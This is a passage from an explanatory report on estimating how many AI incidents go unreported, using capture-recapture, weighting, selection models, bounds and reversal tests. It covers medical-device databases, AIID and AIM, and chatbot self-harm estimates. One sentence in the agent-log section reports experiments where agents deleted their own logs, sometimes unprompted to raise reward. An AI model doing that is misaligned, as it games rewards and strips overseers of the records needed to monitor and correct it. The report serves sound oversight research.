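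A manufacturer can report only the events it learns about, and it often depends on clinicians and patients to tell it. In *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, Kale, Dattani and colleagues (2024) list reasons why device events go unreported, including staff who don't connect the harm with the device or don't know how to report it, and a general habit of not reporting. They expected reporting to be especially poor for indirect harms from AI devices. For example, a wrong suggestion from diagnostic software reaches the patient through a doctor's decision, so the error may look like the doctor's.

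Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor sold directly to consumers, accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63%. They write that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. The 98% seems inconsistent with their own breakdown, in which the four largest product categories together have 776 reports, or 82%. On either figure, most AI devices have few reports or none.

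High report counts don't make the two products the most dangerous. Babic and colleagues point out that the manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting. Many of the 275 reports on the glucose monitor describe mistakes by users, such as testing with expired strips. A remote heart monitoring system had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the intended people. MAUDE also doesn't record how often people use each device, so these totals can't show which monitor has the higher risk per use.

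Many reports on AI devices lack basic details. The date of the event is missing from 32% of them, compared with 22% of reports on medical devices in general, and the reporter's occupation is missing from 30%, compared with 13%. None of the AI reports gives the location of the event, which makes it hard to tell whether a device works worse in one type of clinic than another. The severity category can also be wrong. Two of the 943 reports are classed as deaths in MAUDE, but in one the caller later said that the death was unrelated to the device, and in the other nothing indicated that the device was involved.

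Some failures of AI devices can't appear in individual reports. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, when only 30 of them have it. No single result is clearly a malfunction, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease could still be healthy. The error shows only when someone compares the predictions with the outcomes for the whole group. In the six-stage chain, the chance of detecting this kind of harm is therefore close to zero, whatever the law requires manufacturers to disclose.

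Recalls offer a rough outside check on the database. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024 and found that 43 had been recalled. They searched for each device in MAUDE and in manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries.

| Where the device had a safety record | Devices | Recalled |
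|---|---|---|
| MAUDE and European notices | 16 | 8 (50%) |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 (28%) |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 (17%) |
| Neither | 826 | 22 (2.7%) |

About half of the recalled devices had no record in either source, and 29 of the 43 had no report in MAUDE, so an empty record is weak evidence of safety. We can't conclude that two thirds of harmful events went unreported, because a manufacturer can recall a faulty device before it hurts anyone, and Ren and colleagues, who searched by device and manufacturer name, may have missed some reports. A record is more informative. Of the devices that had one, 27% were recalled, ten times the share among those without, although some of the reports may have followed the recall.

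## Counting unreported events from overlapping records

An analyst can use two incomplete lists of the same events to estimate how many events are on neither. The smaller the proportion of entries the lists have in common, the more events are probably missing from both. The method is called *capture-recapture* because ecologists use it to count animals by marking the ones they catch, releasing them, and checking how many of the next catch are marked. The calculation dates back to at least 1787, according to *Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap*.

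The method is attractive for AI incidents because it doesn't need a complete count for comparison. But it assumes that an event's chance of entering one list is unrelated to its chance of entering the other. The two best-known AI incident databases don't meet that assumption because both draw on news.

### From the overlap to the total

Suppose list A has 100 events, list B has 80, and 40 events are on both. B therefore includes 40% of the events on A. If B was just as likely to include events that are not on A, it includes 40% of all events, so the estimated total is 80/0.4 = 200.

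| | On list B | Not on list B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On list A | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Not on list A | 40 | 60 (estimated) | 100 (estimated) |
| Total | 80 | 120 (estimated) | 200 (estimated) |

Writing $n_A$ and $n_B$ for the lengths of the lists and $n_{AB}$ for the overlap, the estimates are

$$\hat N = \frac{n_A\,n_B}{n_{AB}}, \qquad \text{missing from both} = \frac{(\text{only on A})\times(\text{only on B})}{n_{AB}} = \frac{60\times 40}{40} = 60.$$

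A standard 95% interval for the total runs from about 166 to 231. It allows for chance, but not for any failure of the method's assumptions.

In a real example, Ren and colleagues found records for 52 AI medical devices in the FDA's database and for 41 in European safety notices, with 16 devices in both. The formula gives 133 devices with a reportable problem, 56 more than the two sources contain together. This estimate is probably too low, because a manufacturer that reports diligently in the United States is likely to do so in Europe too.

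### What the estimate assumes

The table shows how the estimate of 200 changes when an assumption fails.

| Assumption | Example of a failure | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Closed population: both lists cover the same set of events | A covers mostly 2024 and B mostly 2025 | Too high |
| Exact matching | The analyst misses 10 of the 40 matches | 267 |
| Exact matching | The analyst wrongly matches 10 more pairs | 160 |
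| Independent lists | B's editors copy 20 more events from A | 167 |
| Equal chances of capture | Both lists favour the same kind of event | Too low |

An analyst can reduce matching errors by checking records more carefully. Independence and equal chances are harder to check, because the evidence would have to come from events missing from both lists. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a Norwegian study of deaths at work, cites the view that neither assumption can be tested directly. The study also gives an example of dependence. If the police and the labour inspectorate know of a death at work, the doctor who examines the body has probably heard of it too and will certify it as work-related. The lists then overlap more than they would by chance, which lowers the estimate.

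According to *On the Estimation of Population Size from a Dependent Triple Record System* (2019), the assumption of equal chances only has to hold for one of the two lists to avoid biasing the estimate, as long as neither list influences the other.

### Prominent and obscure events

The most serious problem for AI incidents occurs when both lists include the same prominent events. Suppose 1,000 events happen, of which 100 are prominent and 900 are obscure. Each list has an 80% chance of including each prominent event and a 2% chance of including each obscure one.

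| | Events | On each list | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent | 100 | 80 | 64 |
| Obscure | 900 | 18 | 0.4 |
| All | 1,000 | 98 | 64.4 |

The estimated total is 98 × 98 / 64.4, or about 149 events, with a 95% interval of roughly 137 to 162. An analyst would conclude that each list holds about two thirds of all events, but each actually holds less than a tenth.

Nobody copied anything here, and within each group the two lists are independent. The error arises because an event on one list is probably prominent and therefore likely to be on the other. If $a$ and $b$ are an event's chances of entering the two lists, and a bar means the average over all events, then in large samples

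$$\hat N \approx N\times\frac{\bar a\,\bar b}{\overline{ab}}.$$

In the example, the fraction is 0.098 × 0.098 / 0.0644 = 0.149. It equals 1 if $a$ and $b$ are uncorrelated, and falls below 1 if both lists tend to include the same events. If each list tends to include the events that the other misses, the estimate is too high. For example, it would be about 2,650 if the second list included 2% of prominent events and 10% of obscure ones.

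Splitting the events by prominence works in principle, since the formula gives 100 prominent and 900 obscure events. In practice, the expected overlap among obscure events is only 0.4, so about 70% of the time there would be no overlap and the formula would divide by zero.

A better second list would catch events regardless of how prominent they are. Inspectors could produce one by auditing a random tenth of AI deployments and recording every incident they found. They would find about 100 events, roughly 10 of them also on the first list. The estimated total would then be 98 × 100 / 9.8 = 1,000. The 95% interval would be wide, from about 450 to 1,370, but it would contain the true total, unlike the interval of 137 to 162.

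### Comparing AIID with AIM

AIID and AIM resemble the prominent-and-obscure example. AIM finds events through Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Mengesha and colleagues think AIM's sources probably overlap substantially with AIID's. An incident that no journalist covers is therefore unlikely to enter either database. News media also favour large or violent events, according to research cited in *Unreported Realities*, so both databases are likely to record the same events.

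The self-harm cases for 2025, six in AIID and three in AIM, show how large the error could be. The formula would give 18 cases if only one case was in both, and six if all three AIM cases were also in AIID. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that there were about 4 million harmful conversations. Even if that estimate were a thousand times too high, capture-recapture would miss almost all the harmful conversations, because it can't detect those that had almost no chance of reaching the news.

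Matching errors could push the estimate in the other direction. AIM's software compares each new event with the ten most similar ones in the database, but its four-day window still leaves duplicates. An unmatched duplicate adds to AIM's event count without adding to the overlap.

Allmendinger and colleagues had to solve this problem when they combined AIID, AIM and AIAAIC. They joined records that cited the same article, then looked for similar descriptions among records dated within 45 days of each other. Dates are an imperfect guide because, in cases where the researchers knew both dates, the database's date was a median of 117 days after the harm began. They told the language model that grouped the records to keep them separate when a match was uncertain, since a wrong merge would erase an incident. That rule is sensible for a catalogue, but the missed matches would inflate a capture-recapture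 estimate.

The estimated total depends heavily on the overlap between the lists. Of the 9,001 incidents in the combined list, 2,872 came from AIID and AIAAIC and the rest only from AIM. To take two invented overlaps, if 2,000 of the 2,872 were also in AIM, the estimated total would be about 11,700, and if 1,000 were, it would be about 20,500. Shared news sources make the estimate too low and missed matches make it too high, so it isn't a safe minimum. The 9,001 separate incidents are a better minimum, provided that they include few duplicates or false reports.

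### Adding more lists

With three lists, an analyst can also estimate how strongly each pair is related by counting how many events on the third list appear on both, one or neither of the other two. The analyst still needs an assumption about the events on none of the lists. *A three-source capture-recapture estimate of the number of new HIV diagnoses* calls this assumption highest-order independence, meaning that the relationship between any two lists is the same whether or not an event is on the third.

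News-based lists are unlikely to meet this condition either. In the prominent-and-obscure example, adding a third list with the same bias toward prominent events and allowing for a link between every pair of lists raises the estimate from 149 to about 346, which is still only a third of the true total.

A different kind of source may help more than another news database. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* reports that two sets of official death records were highly interdependent. The researchers merged them into one list and compared it with church records. An analyst of AI incidents could merge the news-based databases and compare them with insurance claims or user complaints, though severe harm would still be more likely to appear in both sources.

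Zens and Sigman (2026), in *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, used a model that allows for links between sources and for the effect of severity. Their data covered 1,562 recorded incidents from 2014 to 2025, in which 25,712 people died or went missing. They sorted the sources for each incident into four lists: international organisations, governments, charities and other non-governmental groups, and the media. The model estimated totals of 2,170 to 2,952 incidents and 31,922 to 41,413 deaths. The records therefore held 53% to 72% of the incidents but 62% to 81% of the deaths, because incidents with more deaths were more likely to be recorded.

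All four lists came from a single database, whose staff may not have noted every source that reported an incident. Zens and Sigman therefore define their result as the number of deaths that this database missed. Splitting AIID's articles into lists by type of outlet would create the same problem. If AIID's editors stopped looking once they had one good article, the lists would overlap too little and the estimate would be too high.

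### Actions missing from an AI agent's logs

Capture-recapture can work well when one source differs in kind from the others. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used it to estimate how many actions by AI agents were missing from every log. An action here is any tool use that changes data or sends data out. Most such actions are not AI incidents, but a company investigating an incident needs to know how many actions are missing from its logs.

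In the main study, two programs replayed recorded agent sessions while a separate ledger counted every action. The estimator couldn't see the ledger and had three incomplete records:

- activity records from the programs that ran the agents
- access logs from the systems that received the agents' requests
- the end state, meaning the data as it stood after the run, together with outgoing messages

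The activity records and access logs each passed through a relay. In each run of the main test, Theodoro shut down both relays for 15 to 45 seconds, so both sources lost actions from the same period. The outage didn't affect the end state, but the end state didn't show any action that a later one had overwritten or undone.

Theodoro combined the two logs into one list, used the end state as the other, and applied the two-list formula. Each run had 316 to 353 actions, and on average 6.8% of them were in none of the three records. The 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs, and the median error was about four actions. Comparing the two logs alone succeeded in only 10 of the 277 runs, because they had lost many of the same actions and their overlap made them look nearly complete.

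Theodoro planned 300 runs but excluded 23 that failed timing and completeness checks. Most of these problems occurred while the laptop running the study was asleep or low on battery. Counting all 23 as failures gives 269 successes out of 300, which is too few to meet the study's criterion that coverage be reliably above 90%. The exclusions probably didn't inflate the measured coverage much, because the interval contained the true count in 19 of the 20 excluded runs that had full records.

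### How the log estimate fails

In earlier studies, Theodoro deleted lines from complete logs by a chosen rule. When the loss rate was a fifth higher for actions that weren't visible in the end state, interval coverage fell to 0.187. The intervals were barely wider than before, so the problem wasn't apparent from the output.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and the end state shows 600 of them. The logs lose 20% of those 600 and 24% of the other 400. The end state alone then holds 120 actions, the logs alone hold 304, and both hold 480. The formula gives 120 × 304 / 480 = 76 actions missing from both records, but the true number is 96. The estimate is too low because the logs lose a larger share of the actions that the end state doesn't show.

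With much larger differences in the loss rate, coverage returned to about 0.91, but only because the average interval was 1,903 actions wide instead of 39.

Loss of this kind could easily happen outside a simulation. Theodoro cites experiments by Qin and colleagues in which agents deleted parts of their own logs, sometimes unprompted when the deletion raised their reward. An ordinary outage could have a similar effect. In the main study, 44% of the actions from the first fifth of a session were visible in the end state, compared with 81% of those from the last fifth, because later actions often undid earlier ones. The sessions started at different times, so each outage affected a mixture of early and late actions. If all the sessions had started together, an outage might have affected mainly early actions and made the estimate too low.

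Theodoro lists six conditions for relying on the estimate. An analyst has to check them by examining how the logs work, because an analyst can't tell from the estimate whether they hold. The last column shows how they apply to AIID and AIM.

| Condition | Evidence from the studies | AIID and AIM |
|---|---|---|
| No trusted counter numbers every action | A premise: with such a counter, there is no need to estimate | Met |
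| Records match exactly | Coverage as low as 40% when matching relied on what an action did | Not met: matching relies on dates, links and descriptions |
| At least two logs itemise every type of action, and no log loses a batch at once | 76% with a batch tool that no log itemised; 47% when logs lost whole batches | Not met: diffuse harms may never appear as separate events |
| One record is of a different kind | 10 of 277 runs succeeded without the end state | Not met: both rely on news |
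| That record shows the same share of what the other logs lost as of what they kept | 19% when loss was a fifth higher for actions the end state couldn't show | Doubtful: incidents missing from one database tend to be obscure |
| The interval allows for losses in blocks | 56% with a standard interval | Possible, if the analyst knows what goes missing together, such as incidents in one language |

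Duplicates also sharply reduced coverage, to 9% when 5% of the lines appeared twice in all three logs. Estimates based on AIM may therefore be unreliable unless users first remove its duplicates.

The successful result comes from a single setup, in runs of about two minutes with one outage each. Nobody tampered with the logs in that study. Theodoro designed the tasks so that the end state would hide about two fifths of the actions, and chose the estimator after a pilot on the same setup. Many runs replayed the same sessions, so they were not fully independent, and the uncertainty about coverage may be larger than the usual calculation gives. The six conditions all held in the successful runs, but the study did not test each one separately in those runs.

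### Using repeat reports of the same event

Another method needs only one list, if people report the same event more than once. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) developed it in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* for complaints to city governments about problems such as fallen trees. The first report establishes that a problem exists, and later reports show how quickly people report problems of that kind, so researchers can separate the number of problems from residents' readiness to report them.

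The model assumes that reports of an open problem arrive independently at a constant rate $\lambda$. The city starts counting just after the first report and stops when it inspects the problem or after a set period. The estimated rate is

$$\hat\lambda=\frac{\text{number of repeat reports}}{\text{total time spent counting}}.$$

The first report doesn't count, because every known problem has one and including it would make the rate too high.

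Suppose a city knows of 100 fallen branches, inspects each one 10 days after the first report, and receives 50 repeat reports in total. The rate is 50 reports over 1,000 branch-days, or 0.05 per branch per day, so the average wait for a first report is 20 days. If branches lie on the ground for 30 days unless someone reports them, the chance that a branch goes unreported is $e^{-0.05\times30}$, or 22%. The city would then estimate that about 129 branches had fallen in total, including the 100 it knows of.

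Liu and colleagues applied the method to over 100,000 reports in New York and over 900,000 in Chicago. Residents of downtown Manhattan reported similar problems about three times as fast as residents of Queens. In New York, reporting was also faster in neighbourhoods with higher incomes and more college graduates. The researchers checked the method against storm damage, since they knew roughly when it had happened.

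The number of reports on an incident in AIID is probably a poor measure of how likely someone was to notice it in the first place. The version that Richards and colleagues studied had 4,743 reports on 962 incidents, with between one and 58 reports per incident. A handful of people submitted hundreds of reports each, so many of the reports on an incident probably came from the same person and reflect how thorough that person was.

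Suppose each incident has a 2% chance that any contributor will find it, and whoever finds one adds four more articles about it. The method would treat these as four independent repeat reports and estimate the chance of missing an incident as $e^{-4}$, or about 2%, when it is actually 98%.

Liu and colleagues avoided this problem in New York by using anonymised caller records to remove repeat reports from the same person. Doing the same for AIID would be harder, because about one in six of the submissions that Mengesha and colleagues counted was anonymous. Reports from different people aren't independent, since one news story often leads to others, and contributors can see which incidents are already in the database. Counting also has no natural end point, because people may write about an AI incident for years, whereas a city can stop counting reports of a fallen tree when it inspects the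 tree.

The method would suit a company's own complaint system better. Users who report the same fault in a chatbot usually can't see each other's complaints, the company can use account details to remove repeats, and it knows when it fixed the fault. The estimate of unreported faults would still be too low if some faults were much harder to notice than others of the same type, because the company would mostly know about the easily noticed ones.

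## Weights, bounds and how to judge a published risk figure

An analyst who knows something about the reporting probability, perhaps from an audit or from overlapping lists, can use it to correct a risk figure. Detailed knowledge of what gets reported may support a single corrected number. With less information, the analyst can calculate a range, or work out how much reporting would have to change to overturn the conclusion. Some estimates use company and survey data instead of incident reports, but these data have their own problems.

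### Weighting by the reporting probability

If incidents of some kind have a 2% chance of entering the record, each one that does so stands for 50. *Inverse probability weighting* adds up these weights over all recorded incidents:

$$\hat N=\sum_{i}\frac{1}{p_i}.$$

In the simulated comparison of systems A and B, weighting each of A's 18 minor records by 50 and each of its 50 severe records by 2 recovers the true totals of 900 minor and 100 severe incidents.

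This works if the probability that an incident is reported depends only on features in the record. In the invented example below, two products each cause 100 severe incidents. An incident has a 90% chance of entering the record if it happens in public and a 10% chance if it happens inside a company.

| | Product X | Product Y |
|---|---|---|
| True incidents: public, internal | 50, 50 | 10, 90 |
| Recorded incidents: public, internal | 45, 5 | 9, 9 |
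| Estimate if the record notes where each incident happened | 100 | 100 |
| Estimate if it doesn't, using X's average of 50% | 100 | 36 |

In the last row, an audit of product X found that half of its incidents reach the record. A weight of 2 is therefore right for X, but applying it to Y leaves out almost two thirds of Y's incidents. A reader couldn't detect this mistake from Y's 18 records if they don't mention the location.

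Even correct weights can give a noisy estimate. Each of X's five internal records counts for ten incidents, so chance alone typically shifts the estimated total by about 20. Weights also can't recover incidents that have no chance of being recorded, such as those below a law's reporting threshold.

Mengesha and colleagues used a single weight to estimate how many Americans lose money to cryptocurrency investment scams, which the FBI associates with AI-generated media. The FBI received about 42,000 complaints about these scams in 2024 and 62,000 in 2025. In older surveys, only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. Multiplying the complaints by a weight of about 20 gives about 850,000 victims in 2024 and 1.24 million in 2025.

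The 4.8% reporting rate may not fit these victims. Their reported losses average more than $100,000 per complaint, and people who lose that much are probably more likely to complain than the average fraud victim. If 24% of them complained, the estimated totals would be five times too high. But the 4.8% covers complaints to any government body, and some victims must have complained to one other than the FBI, which would make the totals too low. The trend is unaffected because both years use the same weight.

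### Selection models

Weights based on recorded traits can't correct for people who stay away because of the outcome itself. A *selection model* tries to do this by estimating the outcome and the response together. In a survey about life satisfaction, for example, it has one equation for satisfaction and one for reluctance to respond:

$$y^*=\alpha^{T}x+\varepsilon,\qquad r^*=\beta^{T}z+\eta,\qquad \text{corr}(\varepsilon,\eta)=\rho.$$

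Here $x$ and $z$ are known traits, such as education, and $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ are what those traits don't explain. The value of $y^*$ determines which answer a person would give, and a person doesn't respond if $r^*$ is above a threshold. If $\rho$ is zero, then among people with the same traits, response doesn't depend on satisfaction, and ordinary weighting is enough.

Estimating $\rho$ is hard because nobody knows what the missing people would have answered. Lafférs, Mintal and Sutóris (2026), in *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data*, look for signs of reluctance among the people who did respond. Participants in the 2024 American National Election Study rated how much they liked the interview, and those who disliked it also tended to be less satisfied with their lives. The model extrapolates from this pattern, on the assumption that people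 who refused the interview lie further along the same scale.

That requires the interview rating to track willingness to respond, the unexplained parts to follow a joint normal distribution, and the analyst to know or assume how many people didn't respond.

Lafférs and colleagues tested the method on simulated samples of 2,000 people with five possible answers. They set non-response at 50%, 65% or 80% and $\rho$ at 0, 0.3 or 0.6, with 500 runs for each of the nine combinations. In the hardest case, with 80% non-response and $\rho$ at 0.6, a model that assumed the data were missing at random put about a third of the population in the wrong category, compared with less than 4% for the selection model. The 95% interval for $\rho$ contained the true value in at least 91% of runs in every combination.

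These are good results, but the researchers generated the data from the same equations the method assumes. The simulation therefore shows how well the method works when its assumptions hold, and doesn't test what happens when they fail.

With real data, the correction can be large. Assuming 65% non-response, it raised the share of Americans who are "not at all" satisfied with life from 2% to 15%. For that to be true, about 22% of non-respondents would have to be in this group, and the survey has no direct evidence on them. The researchers present the result as an illustration of sensitivity, which seems right. For views on the death penalty, the correction changed almost nothing.

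A regulator that sends incident forms to a known list of hospitals could use this method, with the number of reminders each hospital needed as the sign of reluctance. The method would be much harder to use with AIID, which has no such list.

### Bounds

When no assumption about the missing incidents seems safe, an analyst can calculate the most extreme values they allow. Suppose a database holds 40 incidents, 30 of them severe, and 400 happened in total. The 360 missing incidents could all be minor or all be severe, so the true severe share lies between

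$$\frac{30}{400}=7.5\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{30+360}{400}=97.5\%.$$

The range is 90 percentage points wide because 90% of the incidents are missing. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (2020) reached the same result for infections early in the pandemic. Without further assumptions, the range for the infection rate was at least as wide as the share of people who had not been tested, so the test results barely narrowed the possible rate for the whole population.

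A weak assumption can narrow the range. If severe incidents are at least as likely to be reported as minor ones, and $S$ is the true number of severe incidents, then

$$\frac{30}{S}\ \ge\ \frac{10}{400-S},\qquad\text{so}\qquad S\le 300.$$

The severe share is then at most 75%, the share in the record. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* makes the equivalent assumption that infection was more common among tested people, since testing mostly required symptoms or contact with a known case.

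For AI incidents, the assumption is reasonable when harm happens in public but less reasonable when only the company knows about it. If fear of lawsuits made severe incidents half as likely to be reported as minor ones, the true share of severe incidents would be 86%, above the supposed maximum.

The lower limit needs an assumption about how much more likely severe incidents are to be reported. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, does this for infections by letting the user set a limit on how strongly testing targets infected people. He states the limit as an odds ratio, but a ratio of probabilities is simpler here. If a severe incident is between 1 and $k$ times as likely to be reported as a minor one, the true severe share lies between $30/(30+10k)$ and 75%. With $k=10$, the lower limit is 23%.

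The analyst also needs to know where the total of 400 came from. It could come from an audit of a random sample of AI deployments, a survey that asks users about harm, or capture-recapture if its assumptions hold. If the total is uncertain, the analyst can try several values.

| True total | No assumption | Severe at least as likely to be reported | Severe 1 to 10 times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
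| 50 | 60% to 80% | 60% to 75% | 60% to 75% |
| 100 | 30% to 90% | 30% to 75% | 30% to 75% |
| 400 | 7.5% to 97.5% | 7.5% to 75% | 23% to 75% |
| 4,000 | 0.75% to 99.75% | 0.75% to 75% | 23% to 75% |

In the last column, the total no longer affects the result once it is large. An analyst who can defend a limit on the difference in reporting can therefore estimate the severe share without a good estimate of how many incidents are missing.

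Bounds can also show that a trend is unknown. Mengesha and colleagues wanted to know whether AI-enabled data breaches at large financial firms were increasing, and used figures from the telecoms company Verizon. Recorded breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, but Verizon didn't know the size of the firm in another 648 breaches in the first year and 892 in the second. The true number of recorded breaches at large firms could have been anywhere from 117 to 765 in the first year and from 50 to 942 in the second. The change could have been anything from a 93% fall to an eightfold rise, and Mengesha and colleagues declined to give a trend.

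Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, recommend bounds for studies that use AIID, because the database over-represents highly visible events. They leave calculating the bounds to future work.

A set of plausible scenarios is often more useful than the most extreme ones. McMinn and colleagues estimated that Finns aged 30 to 79 drank an average of 80 grams of alcohol a week, assuming that people who had skipped the survey drank as much as participants with similar traits and health records. They then assumed that non-participants who had been hospitalised or died because of alcohol drank much more than participants with the same outcomes. Doubling these non-participants' consumption raised the national average only to about 82 grams, and multiplying it by 17 raised it to about 115. Readers who find a factor of 17 implausible can still see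 the effect of a smaller one.

### The reversal test

For a trend, the analyst can ask how much reporting would have to change to reverse the conclusion. The calculation is short:

$$\text{true ratio of risks}=\frac{\text{apparent ratio of risks}}{\text{ratio of average reporting probabilities}}.$$

Suppose recorded incidents per use rise by a third. If the average reporting probability also rose by a third, for example from 3% to 4%, the risk didn't change. If reporting rose by more than that, the risk fell, as it did in the simulated trend. Readers can apply this test without knowing the reporting probability, which is usually unknown, because they only have to judge whether it could have changed by that much.

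Srivastava and Sah suggest another measure, the *E-value*, which is the strength an unmeasured factor would need to explain away an association. For a risk ratio $RR$ it equals $RR+\sqrt{RR(RR-1)}$, which gives 2 for a 33% rise. This would make the rise look more robust than it is, because the E-value describes a hidden factor linked to both the supposed cause and the harm. A change in reporting multiplies the count directly, so an increase in reporting by a factor of 1.33 is enough to explain the rise.

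Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 self-driving car crashes with injury or property damage in NHTSA's records for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. They estimated that the cars' mileage grew from 57 million to 187 million miles, so reported crashes per million miles fell by 42%, from 9.4 to 5.4. If the true risk had stayed the same, the share of crashes that were reported would have had to fall by 42%.

Reporting probably did fall somewhat, because NHTSA narrowed its reporting rule in June 2025. If the new rule removed half of all crashes from the record after 16 June (roughly the share of minor crashes with a stationary vehicle in Teoh and colleagues' data), average reporting for the year fell by about 27%, and the true risk per mile fell by about 20%, less than half the apparent drop. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that the risk fell by less than the figures show. Mengesha and colleagues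 assumed that their crash counts were accurate to within about 10%, a margin too small to cover a 27% fall in reporting.

### Harmful chatbot conversations about self-harm

The estimate by Mengesha and colleagues for chatbots and self-harm doesn't rely on incident reports. Of the conversations in which US users sought support, they estimated that 2.4 million out of 4 million were harmful in 2024 and 4 million out of 12 million in 2025, so the harm per conversation fell to

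$$\frac{4/2.4}{12/4}\approx 0.56$$

of its earlier level.

They began with the number of people who use ChatGPT each week, took the 18% who are in the United States, and used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to scale up the figure to include other chatbots. They then assumed that 0.15% of users have a relevant conversation each week, and multiplied by the share of such conversations that go wrong. The table shows these steps for three months. The July column and the monthly totals are rough calculations from their inputs.

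| | January 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly US users, all chatbots | 34 million | about 160 million | 243 million |
| Relevant conversations in the month | 220,000 | 1 million | 1.6 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 60% | 8% |
| Harmful conversations in the month | 130,000 | 600,000 | 130,000 |

On these inputs, harmful conversations rose almost fivefold by July 2025 and were back at their January 2024 level by December. The yearly totals don't show this fall, and Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a reversal within a year. They state that absolute harm is increasing, which is true of the yearly totals but not of the later months.

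#### The assumptions

The 0.15% comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which reports the share of weekly users whose conversations include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This category is narrower than seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. OpenAI measured the share in 2025, and the estimate applies it to both years and to every chatbot.

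The share may well have changed, because people now use ChatGPT differently. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports that practical advice has replaced writing as the most common kind of request. An error in the share would change the growth in exposure and in total harm, but not the risk. If the true share in 2024 was 0.10%, there were a third fewer relevant conversations that year than assumed and also a third fewer harmful ones, so the harm per conversation is still 60%.

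The share of harmful responses matters much more. Mengesha and colleagues set this share at about 60% up to July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, based on OpenAI's tests of successive models. OpenAI deployed the improved model on 3 October, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). In the automated tests, 77% of the previous GPT-5 model's responses met OpenAI's standard, compared with 91% of the new model's.

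OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad responses, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. A response can also fall short of the company's standard without encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it. The totals of 2.4 and 4 million are therefore probably too high, perhaps by a lot. The ratio of 0.56 could still be right if failures fell by the same proportion in ordinary conversations as in the tests.

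Another of OpenAI's measurements suggests a smaller improvement than the 87% fall, from 60% to 8%, that the estimate implies. Clinicians who graded 630 responses found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new GPT-5 model than from the older GPT-4o. Their judgements are uncertain too, since pairs of clinicians agreed on only 71% to 77% of responses across the mental-health topics.

Other chatbots may not have improved at the same pace as ChatGPT. ChatGPT's share of use fell from around 80% to 60% over the two years, so the 2025 estimate depends more on the assumption that the others behave like it. Anthropic has published its own evaluations of how its Claude models handle these conversations, and a later estimate could use separate figures for each company where the tests are comparable.

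The next table recalculates the ratio under different assumptions, with steady growth in users during 2025 and a third of conversations on other chatbots.

| Assumption | Harm per conversation in 2025, relative to 2024 |
|---|---|
| As published | 0.56 |
| Other chatbots didn't improve | 0.70 |
| ChatGPT improved by the clinicians' 52%, from August | 0.71 |
| ChatGPT improved by 52%, but only from October | 0.81 |
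| ChatGPT improved by 52% from October, and other chatbots didn't improve | 0.87 |

Every version shows a fall, but the fall is only 13% in the last one. All of them also assume that 60% of responses were harmful throughout 2024, although Mengesha and colleagues had no data on models before GPT-4o. The last version would show a rise if the true figure for 2024 was below about 52%, and the published version would show one only if it was below a third.

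#### The uncertainty weights

Mengesha and colleagues roughly judged that each harm total could be wrong by a factor of 2 and each exposure total by a factor of 1.5. Together, these factors imply a 95% range for the ratio of about 0.18 to 1.73. The range extends above 1, so on their own assumptions the risk might have risen.

If read as the probability that the risk fell, Mengesha and colleagues' 59% weight for growing exposure with falling risk makes the evidence for a fall look weaker than it is under their assumptions. Before a final adjustment, their factors give about an 82% chance that the risk fell and a 14% chance that it rose, with the rest too close to call. The method then treats only the difference between those two chances, just under 70%, as classifiable and moves everything else to "unclassifiable".

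The range may be too wide because the calculation draws errors in harm and exposure independently, although errors in the shared user numbers would mostly cancel. Errors in grading responses cancel only if they are the same in both years.

#### Does stable bias cancel?

Mengesha and colleagues expect stable biases to cancel between periods if the method of measurement stays the same. This holds when the bias multiplies both years' figures by the same factor. For example, if OpenAI's tests always overstate the failure rate threefold, the ratio between the two years' rates is unaffected.

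A constant number of false positives doesn't cancel out, however. Suppose the true share of users with relevant conversations doubles from 0.05% to 0.10%, and the detection system wrongly flags another 0.05% in both years. The measured share then rises by only half, from 0.10% to 0.15%. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of such rare conversations. It also warns that its future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones, so a change in measurement method could look like a change in risk in an update for 2026.

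The argument about stable bias is even weaker for incident reports. The number of matching AIID entries per harmful conversation rose 3.6-fold between the two years. Individual cases rose from two to six, which is a 1.8-fold rise per harmful conversation. These counts are very small, but they don't support the assumption that reporting was stable. An analyst who divided the AIID entries by exposure would have concluded that the risk doubled, while one who used the individual cases would have found no change.

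### A checklist for published figures

1. What counts as one event? Mengesha and colleagues recommend a question that names who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. A good figure also says whether near misses count and how the analyst handled duplicates.

2. What is the exposure? It should cover the same systems, places and dates as the incidents, and should include only uses in which the harm could have happened.

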